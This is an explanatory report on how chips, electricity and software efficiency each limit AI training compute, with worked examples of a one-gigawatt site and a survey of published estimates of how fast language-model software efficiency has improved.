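# Hardware, algorithms and energy as separate limits on AI progress

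## The three inputs and how they combine

Most current AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are programs containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it text, images or other examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the output fits the examples. The result is called a model, and running it to produce answers is called inference. Both training and inference consist of enormous amounts of arithmetic. A developer's progress depends on the chips that do the arithmetic, the methods and data that determine what a given amount of arithmetic achieves, and the electricity the chips consume.

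One of several ways to divide the inputs to AI progress is into hardware, algorithms and energy. This division is useful for studying what might slow progress, because shortages of chips and electricity arise in different industries and need different remedies.

### What each input covers

Hardware means AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. It estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Computation is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Hardware also includes the stacks of high-bandwidth memory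 beside each processor, which feed it data, and the network that joins thousands of chips into one machine, because a fast processor would sit idle without them.

The term "algorithms" here covers the design of the network, the training procedure and the data. Data is included because selecting cleaner text might, for example, halve the arithmetic a model needs to reach the same ability, just as a better network design might. Software progress, which many writers call algorithmic progress, is any improvement in algorithms or data that lowers the computation needed for a given capability.

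Energy means the electricity supply, which consists of power plants and the grid connections that let a site draw on the public network. A gigawatt measures the rate of electricity use, and a terawatt-hour measures the amount used. Running at one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, all at once and at full load, would take about 30 gigawatts. New York State's peak demand is about 31 gigawatts.

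Energy efficiency, the number of FLOP a chip performs per joule of electricity, is a property of the hardware, but it also determines how much computation a gigawatt of power can support. Epoch AI finds that the efficiency of leading chips has improved by roughly 40% a year. How long that can continue depends on chip physics.

### The accounting

Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training one model. It is a product of four factors:

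> training compute = chips running × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed × seconds

This standard calculation has some legal weight because the European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a threshold. In the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Act applies to developers, the European Commission multiplies the same four factors. In one example, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100. Assuming that the chips reached half their rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the total is 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer keeps the hardware secret, training compute for a standard language model can still be estimated as about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

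The formula includes the share of peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for their own memory or for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report 41% for Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s. They also benchmarked a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s at intervals through 2024. The share rose from 34% to 54% on the same chips because Nvidia's engineers kept improving the code that runs on them. That gain came from software, but the formula counts it as training compute, so including it under software progress as well would count it twice.

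Numerical precision also makes the FLOP figure harder to interpret. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the number of digits a chip works with doubles its throughput. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer who switches to shorter numbers can report twice the FLOP from the same chips and electricity. The Commission's count also covers only part of a laboratory's chip use. It includes the computation used to generate non-public synthetic data (examples written by another model), but leaves out evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research that only informed the engineers.

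Electricity enters through the number of chips running:

> chips running = the smaller of (chips owned) and (available power ÷ power per installed chip)

Power per installed chip means the chip's own draw plus its share of the power used by the servers, networking and cooling around it. The total equals the smaller of the two quantities, not their product. The smaller one is therefore the binding constraint, and increasing the other adds nothing.

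Software comes in last, as a multiplier:

> effective compute = training compute × software efficiency gain

Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of an earlier reference date. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Hernandez and Brown, then both at OpenAI, made early use of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They observed that hardware and software gains multiply. The compute used in the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold, which implies a software factor of 25. Those figures are now out of date, but multiplying the two gains is still the usual method.

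Effective compute is a less precise concept than the formula suggests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that it is relative to a chosen measure of performance, so a new method can multiply it by three on one test and by much less on another. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the economy, uses effective compute as its key input. It acknowledges that the framework leaves out the availability and quality of data, reduces software progress to a single dimension, and misses improvements whose value differs between small and large runs.

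### A one-gigawatt site

Suppose a developer has one gigawatt of power at a single site and trains for 100 days on chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts once installed. Each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

One gigawatt can power a little over 700,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practice, so together they perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). By the parameter-and-token rule, that would train a standard language model of 4 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens. That much compute is nearly 3,700 times the amount in the Commission's billion-parameter case.

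The inputs are for an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Its rated speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵. To calculate the power per chip, Epoch AI starts with the 700 watts the chip itself draws. Nvidia's eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, 1.82 times what the eight chips draw alone, and cooling and other losses in the building add a further 8%. This brings the total to 1,376 watts per chip.

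That figure is at the low end. For sites with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power draw by 2.44. Most of the difference comes from the allowance for the building's cooling and electrical losses. The 8% is based on Google's published efficiency figures, whereas the higher estimate allows 40% at peak load. A site with a hard limit on its grid connection has to plan for the peak. With the higher multiplier, an H100 takes 1.7 kilowatts, the gigawatt runs about 585,000 of them, and the total falls to 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The uncertainty about power overhead therefore changes the example's total by perhaps a fifth, and the uncertainty about the share of peak speed is at least as large.

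When power is the binding constraint, the same total can be calculated more directly, without counting chips. One gigawatt for 100 days is 2.4 terawatt-hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁵ joules. At its rated speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Half of the electricity goes to things other than the chip, and the chip reaches 40% of its peak, which leaves nearly 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each joule that enters the site. Multiplying this by the number of joules gives the total, so energy efficiency matters a great deal to a developer who is short of power. A GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts, according to Patel and Nishball, so a gigawatt runs far fewer of them than H100s, but the total still rises because each new generation does more work per joule.

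Now let the developer own a million H100s, more than the site can run, and double one thing at a time.

| Change | Chips owned | Chips the power can run | Chips running | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Twice the chips | 2,000,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
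| Twice the power | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Twice the software efficiency | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Twice the chips and twice the power | 2,000,000 | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 | 4.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

The extra million chips go unused. Doubling the power increases effective compute by less than half, because the developer runs out of chips. Better software doubles effective compute whether chips or power are scarce. If the developer had started with exactly as many chips as the site could run, adding only chips or only power would have changed nothing.

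The table assumes a fixed share of peak speed, which fails at larger sizes because chips spend more time passing data around as more of them work on one model. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) used a simulator to search for the best arrangement of very large runs. It found that with most 2024 technology, the share begins to fall at around 10²⁸ FLOP, about four times the compute in the example. The result is theoretical, and the paper also examines how far better hardware and algorithms could raise the limit. Still, doubling chips and power together may eventually stop doubling training compute.

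### How separate the inputs are

Different industries supply the three inputs. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most complex machines that TSMC needs. Electricity comes from utilities, plant builders and grid operators, which also serve other customers. Research groups produce the software. Lead times differ too. Chip factories and power lines have to be built, whereas the improved Nvidia code that Patel and Nishball benchmarked ran on chips already in place. Chip makers are working at dimensions that approach single atoms, and power supply is limited by the availability of land, turbines and transmission capacity, but no one has identified a comparable physical limit for algorithms.

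Power limits also depend more on location than chip limits do. According to IFP, an American think tank, near-term shortages of memory and of advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one chip) affect data centres everywhere, whereas the main technological barrier to building them in the United States is the availability of power. A developer can ship chips to a country with spare electricity much more easily than it can bring that electricity to the chips.

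The inputs are still not independent. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar and computation per watt have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips has required roughly the same amount of power over time. Total power use therefore grows with spending on chips, despite the efficiency gains.

Past growth also shows how the inputs are linked. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute of the largest models since 2018 and found that the number of chips rose about 1.7-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.4-fold and the length of training 1.5-fold. These multiply to slightly less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because some figures are missing for many models. Using more chips takes more gigawatts, unless each chip draws less. Training for longer uses more terawatt-hours but no more gigawatts, so a developer who can wait can train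 a larger model on a limited grid connection.

Algorithmic progress also depends on hardware, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* warns for this reason against reading shares of effective-compute growth as causes. If chips and software each contributed a factor of ten over some period, each accounts for half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, but the software half might not have happened without the chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some software improvements save much compute only when the training run is large. If so, the software multiplier depends partly on training compute, and multiplying separate hardware and software figures gives only an approximation.

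### The older division: compute, data and algorithms

The more familiar scheme also has three parts. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of how fast training runs had grown, names algorithmic innovation, data and compute as the factors that drive AI. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave the scheme its best-known name. Time has used the scheme to explain to general readers why people in the field expect progress to continue.

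The older scheme treats data as a separate input and compute as a single one. This report counts data as part of algorithms, which hides the possibility that developers run short of good text while their methods keep improving, but leaves room to split compute into hardware and energy. There was little reason to make that split when OpenAI did its analysis. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that begins OpenAI's series of modern results, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips and physics to limit their efficiency, but did not mention a shortage of electricity. As late as 2023, a forecasting model from Epoch AI calculated compute by multiplying investment by FLOP per dollar, with no term for power. The assumption was that anyone with enough money could get the electricity, which was reasonable while sites were small.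 But according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at gigawatt scale a buyer with money and chips may still have to wait for a power connection.

### What a single bottleneck leaves out

A calculator from Stanford University's *Economics of the AI Supercycle*, a seminar taught by a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital, reduces the idea of a binding constraint to its simplest form. Students set yearly growth rates for four parts of the supply, and the calculator takes the lowest as the growth rate of the whole. The defaults are 45% for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 35% for networks and 15% for energy, so energy limits supply growth to 15%. Raising chip production to 80% doesn't change that result, but raising energy to 50% increases supply growth to 28%, because memory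 bandwidth is then the slowest to grow.

This model works well as a lesson in why relieving one shortage exposes the next. Stanford University calls it a "pedagogical toy" and lists its simplifications: it treats the factors as independent although more chips need more energy, allows only one bottleneck at a time, ignores differences between regions and between training and inference, and treats growth as smooth when it actually comes in jumps.

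That list omits some problems that matter more to anyone using the answer. One is that the calculator compares growth rates, but which input limits progress at a given time depends on current levels. Suppose a developer has a million chips and enough power for two million. If its number of chips grows by 45% a year and its power supply by 15%, chips remain the limit for about three years, even though power grows more slowly throughout.

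The rates are also in different units. Chip production is measured in FLOP/s, which already includes improvements in each chip, but energy is measured in gigawatts. If chips get 40% more efficient each year, 15% more power supports about 60% more computation, and energy is no longer the slowest of the four. Memory bandwidth is a rate per chip, so it is a poor guide to the total when the number of chips is rising. The default for chip production also looks far too low. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or roughly 150% growth a year. With defaults like these, no one can use the calculator to identify which input is short.

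It also leaves out software. In the one-gigawatt example, doubling the efficiency of a developer's methods gave the same effective compute as buying another million chips and a second gigawatt of power to run them.

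## How fast software has improved, and how that is measured

In the formula for effective compute, software is a single multiplier on training compute. Researchers can't count it directly, as they can chips, so they infer it by comparing models from different dates. If a newer model does as well as an older one with a tenth of the training compute, they credit the tenfold saving to better algorithms and data. For language models, central estimates of the improvement run from about 3-fold to about 20-fold a year, and most of the uncertainty ranges around them span more than an order of magnitude.

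### Holding capability fixed

The older of the two main methods tracks how much computation it takes to reach a level of ability that some model has already reached. The researcher picks a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, and lists the models that reach it, with the date and training compute of each. Only the record-setters matter, meaning models that got there with less compute than any before them. A line through their compute figures, drawn on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly rate of decline. With just two models the calculation is a single step:

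> yearly gain = (compute of earlier model ÷ compute of later model)^(1 ÷ years between them)

Suppose a certain score took 10²⁴ FLOP when a model first reached it, and 10²³ FLOP two years later. The compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10) per year. At that rate it halves roughly every seven months.

Hernandez and Brown applied this method to image classifiers. By 2019, training a classifier to match AlexNet's 2012 performance took 97.7% less compute, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which is a 44-fold improvement in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown considered efficiency easy to measure, because every training run produces a learning curve that shows how much compute it took to reach a given score. They proposed treating gains of only twofold every five years as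 a sign that progress had slowed. Efficiency has since become much harder to measure, because developers of the largest language models rarely publish even their total compute.

Benchmarks cause trouble too, because new models soon get nearly everything right and the trend line ends. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted all of these numbers to 1,324 scores using the equation

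> score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the original GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Ho and colleagues defined overlapping bands of capability on that scale, each 0.3 units wide, and measured how fast the compute needed to enter each band fell. Across ten bands, it fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The estimate for the band from 1.3 to 1.6 was 300, but moving the band up by 0.1 units lowered it to 10. No band held more than 12 models, so one unusual pair can determine the slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the yearly gain would exceed 200 million times.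 Ho and colleagues treat these estimates as a rough check and put more trust in a statistical model.

### Fitting compute, capability and date together

The statistical method uses many models at once, but it needs an assumption about how compute and capability are related. Ho and colleagues assume a straight line:

> C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is training compute, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. Better methods raise b, so a model reaches the same capability with less compute.

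Compute and software have improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate with a simple fit. To isolate k, Ho and colleagues compared models within families that a developer had built with one recipe at several sizes. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

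Once k is known, subtraction gives b for every model. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Gaining that much through compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)), so software progress cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. A developer whose compute stayed constant would still have gained about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units a year by which the best models improved.

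Because k is part of an exponent, small changes in it greatly change the estimate. The Llama 2 models alone give k = 0.20 and a gain of a factor of 4 per year. The Llama 3.1 models alone give k = 0.12 and a factor of 20, because if extra compute helps less, more of the improvement must come from software. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. Their full range is a factor of 1 to 50 per year.

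They also fitted the data in other ways. Estimating k from all models together, instead of within families, gives 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, depending on which models define the frontier. These figures are probably too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better software, and the fit attributes some of the software's effect to compute. A single regression of capability on compute and date gives 20 times a year. The group's estimates from the same collection of scores therefore range from under 3 to 20 times a year, depending on how the data are fitted. Every version also assumes that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which is doubtful.

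### The published estimates

Anson Ho, who led that study, also led an earlier Epoch AI paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). His 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The Least Understood Driver of AI*, collects the available estimates and adds his own best guess. It includes work by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, and an estimate by Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk.

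| Estimate | Method | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Mainly statistical | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical | 3 to 4 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main result | Statistical | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, single regression | Statistical | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) |
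| Ho and colleagues, capability bands | Fixed capability | 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 |
| Scher (2025) | Fixed capability | 16 times (median); 20 as overall guess | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Most later writers quote the figure from the 2024 paper, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the paper found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.4. The interval in the table is much wider because it comes from a later calculation with updated data, which left the central estimate unchanged but raised the upper limit tenfold.

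Ho contributed to five of the seven rows, so they are not seven independent measurements. His own guess of 10 is a judgement that he writes could change from one day to the next. It is higher than most of the statistical results partly because he means it to cover all of training, including the later stages that the older studies left out.

In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho also compares two OpenAI models directly. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's other models, Ho converts that improvement into a software gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one test, but it needs fewer assumptions than the regressions do, and it supports the lower part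 of his range.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the explanation is a shortage of data. Such a study needs a date, a capability score and a training-compute figure for each model, but for many leading models the compute figure is missing or is an outsider's estimate. The sixfold result depends on a value of k that came from only twelve models.

Whitfill raised a more damaging objection to the 2024 paper. Its equation made software quality depend only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratory with the best methods also buys the most chips, its models are better for both reasons, but the whole difference is counted as an effect of compute, and the estimate of software progress is too low. The estimate can also be too high, if the later years of the data contain more models from skilful developers and this change in who is publishing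 is counted as progress over time. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, and Ho, in the essay for Epoch AI, accepts that this may be a devastating rebuttal. Measuring k within families, as the 2025 study did, deals with part of the problem, because the models in a family share one developer's software, but the yearly rise in b still mixes developers together.

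Progress in post-training is also poorly measured. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training), then train it further to follow instructions or reason through problems step by step (post-training). The 2024 paper covered only pre-training. The 2025 studies capture some post-training gains through benchmark scores, but hardly any developers publish how much compute they use for post-training, so no one can calculate a proper trend. The available figures are for single advances. Ho and Arden Berg put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on difficult science and mathematics questions, which can't be converted into a yearly rate. Anthropic did once give a yearly figure for post-training, 3 times, but as an informal estimate that it didn't explain.

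Developers may also tune models to widely watched benchmarks, which would make rising scores exaggerate progress. Ho and colleagues tested this by splitting recent benchmarks into those on which a major laboratory had publicly reported a score and those on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about selective tuning, but it does not show whether benchmark scores as a whole improve faster than usefulness in ordinary work. Ho thinks the possibility that they do should lower the estimates a little.

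The largest gap in the table, between Scher's figure and the lower ones, is probably mostly because the numbers measure different things. Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match another model's existing capability falls. A developer who is catching up has help that the pioneer lacked, such as distillation, a common technique in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case described in the essay for Epoch AI, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. That is a thirtyfold software gain only if the calculation leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to copy the resulting model's abilities, but it doesn't give anyone a better model for the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

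For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled from their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimated rate of progress only from a factor of 6 a year to 5, though developers often don't disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may also have involved it. Progress was faster, a factor of about 9 a year, when they tracked the models with the most efficient software at each date rather than the most capable ones. Forecasting what the largest training runs will achieve requires the frontier rate, while the catch-up rate is more useful for estimating how soon a smaller developer can reproduce today's best model.

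### The case that the rates are overstated

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks much of the talk of exponential software progress is confused. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he treats improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as the design of the network and the rule for adjusting its parameters, separately from other gains. Excluding the transformer, the network design behind current chatbots, he estimates that these improvements have made training at most about 10 times more compute-efficient since 2018, or around 30% a year. He attributes most of the 2024 paper's rate to two one-off changes that saved more compute as training runs grew. He stresses that he has no experience training language models, and he raised his estimate from an earlier version of the post after readers objected.

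Byrnes also disputes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the gain was perhaps 4 times a year. Over seven years that compounds to a factor of about 16,000, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe. He suspects double counting. As a company adds chips, the share of peak speed they reach can fall, and engineers rewrite code to restore it. The company might record that as a software gain, even though the training-compute formula already includes it. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the whole seven years. Byrnes answered that even a generous reading of Amodei's remarks implies a total of at least 3,000.

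As a check on his own view, Byrnes used nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy trained nanochat in three hours on eight H100s for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, and Byrnes suggests how that might break down:

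- 6 times from cheaper hardware;
- 5 times from better learning algorithms;
- 2.5 times from code that fits the chips better;
- 8 times from better training data.

Only the first factor is based on a measured trend, and Byrnes chose the other three to show that his view could account for the total. The total is still useful. Excluding the hardware factor leaves a 100-fold saving, or 1.9 times a year. Also excluding the better-fitting code, which belongs under the share of peak speed, leaves 40-fold, or 1.7 times a year. Learning algorithms alone, Byrnes's strict category, give about 1.26 times a year.

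So part of the dispute is about definitions, since most forecasters do count better data as software progress, but a real disagreement remains. At 10 times a year, software would have improved by a factor of ten million over seven years, not 40 or 100. A low number from nanochat is to be expected, because GPT-2 was tiny by current standards and the comparison doesn't measure abilities that only appeared with later kinds of post-training. But together with the gpt-oss comparison, it makes a sustained rate near the top of the published ranges hard to believe.

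Readers of Byrnes's post raised other objections. One listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that his main source on learning algorithms had not tested, and claimed that one of them alone, a new method for adjusting parameters called Muon, improved efficiency by about a factor of two. One of that source's authors replied that it covered only 2012 to 2023 and that later advances were important but out of scope. Another reader argued that post-training counts as efficiency because it lets a smaller model do what once took a larger one. Byrnes answered that the 2024 paper scored models by how well they predicted text, which post-training hardly affects. The reader accepted this point about the paper but thought it showed that the measure was obsolete, since developers now put so much of their effort into reasoning.

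One exchange also bears on Whitfill's objection. A reader pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matches two families of openly published models from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the training compute. The reader took this as proof that large software gains exist without distillation. Byrnes noted that DeepMind had far more books to train on, about 2.1 terabytes compared with 0.1. Whatever the cause, an equation in which software depends only on the date cannot represent an older model being more efficient than newer ones.

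### Evidence from prices

The price of running a model offers a check that does not depend on secret training figures. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines old price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the cost of a whole test rather than of a single token, which matters because reasoning models may have a low price per token but produce many tokens. The paper then estimates how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell, concentrating on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance.

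The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. Those declines reflect better software, cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes in two steps.

They dealt with competition first, by looking only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company with suitable chips can offer such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Among these models the cost fell 4.6 times a year on the science questions and 4.7 times on the mathematics. To remove hardware, they divided by the yearly improvement in what a dollar buys in chips. They took this to be a 30% fall in cost, which means dividing by 1.43, and were left with 3.2 and 3.3 times a year. The 90% interval for the science questions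 is 1.5 to 6.8. (The hardware source they cite reports a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a slightly smaller fall in cost and would lift both results to about 3.5.)

The threefold figure depends heavily on which models are counted. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, rather than only those that were the best value at each date, the hardware-adjusted gain on the science questions dropped to a factor of 0.85, which would mean that software got slightly worse. They attribute this to many developers aiming at speed or at abilities the test doesn't cover. The decline in cost also varies with the level of performance. Before any adjustment, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on the science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

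This result and the 2024 paper's 3 times a year measure different things, although Tadepalli regards them as agreeing. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training it for longer or by distilling it from a larger one, but both take more compute before anyone uses the model. By one estimate that Tadepalli cites, cutting the cost of running a model tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation. One reader objected that distillation gives a single jump, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that a better large model can be distilled into a smaller model that does what a bigger one did before, so the cost of running a model with a given ability keeps falling for as long as the largest models improve. If he is right, some of the fall in running costs depends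 on continued growth in training compute.

Tadepalli nevertheless combines the two kinds of evidence in a model of automated AI research. Half the weight goes to the price result, and the rest is split equally among the 2024 paper, an estimate for image classifiers, and an estimate of only 9% a year that counts just the gains independent of the size of the training run. The pooled rate is 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Leaving out the 9% estimate would raise it to about 3. The pool also omits the higher estimates from 2025, and three of its four inputs cover mostly pre-2024 progress, so it is weak evidence on whether software has improved faster since reasoning models arrived.

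## Where the software gains came from, and how far they rest on hardware

Software has been getting several times more efficient each year, which may suggest that AI's recent improvement came mostly from better algorithms. This seems plausible partly because researchers can test a change to a training recipe in days or weeks, while chip factories and power plants take years to build. For example, the final experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares several generations of language-model design, took three days on eight graphics chips. More direct evidence is that some recent models, most famously GPT-5, improved without a larger training run.

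### A better model from a smaller training run

Until 2025, each whole-number GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. The exact amounts are uncertain, but GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than even GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

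The explanation is post-training. For most language models before late 2024, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then the methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with rough costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance. The total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

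OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments. In post-training, a model has to attempt huge numbers of tasks, and each attempt takes more compute when the model is larger. Competition also gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If this account is right, a shortage of compute helped push OpenAI towards a smaller training run for GPT-5, so GPT-5 is poor evidence that hardware had stopped mattering.

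GPT-5 was still part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest runs by any developer were growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat rivals' best models. Anson Ho similarly observed in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

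Part of this was a one-off opportunity. When post-training takes 1% of the compute budget, a developer can multiply it by ten with little effect on the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further increases would then raise the total substantially. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that the pattern would last little more than a year and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

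### What developers changed

Much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). A model uses as much arithmetic on a useless token as on an informative one, so a developer who removes the useless ones gets a better model from the same number of FLOPs. In 2019 the standard public collection of training text, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were scraping far more of the web and training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

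Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data and better training recipes. They trained small models on combinations of public text collections and published recipes, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, the 2025 data gave a 12-fold compute saving over the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold saving over the 2019 recipe.

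Multiplying those savings gives a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han compared the complete 2019 combination with the complete 2025 one, the gain was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The savings evidently overlap, so multiplying separately measured improvements exaggerates the total.

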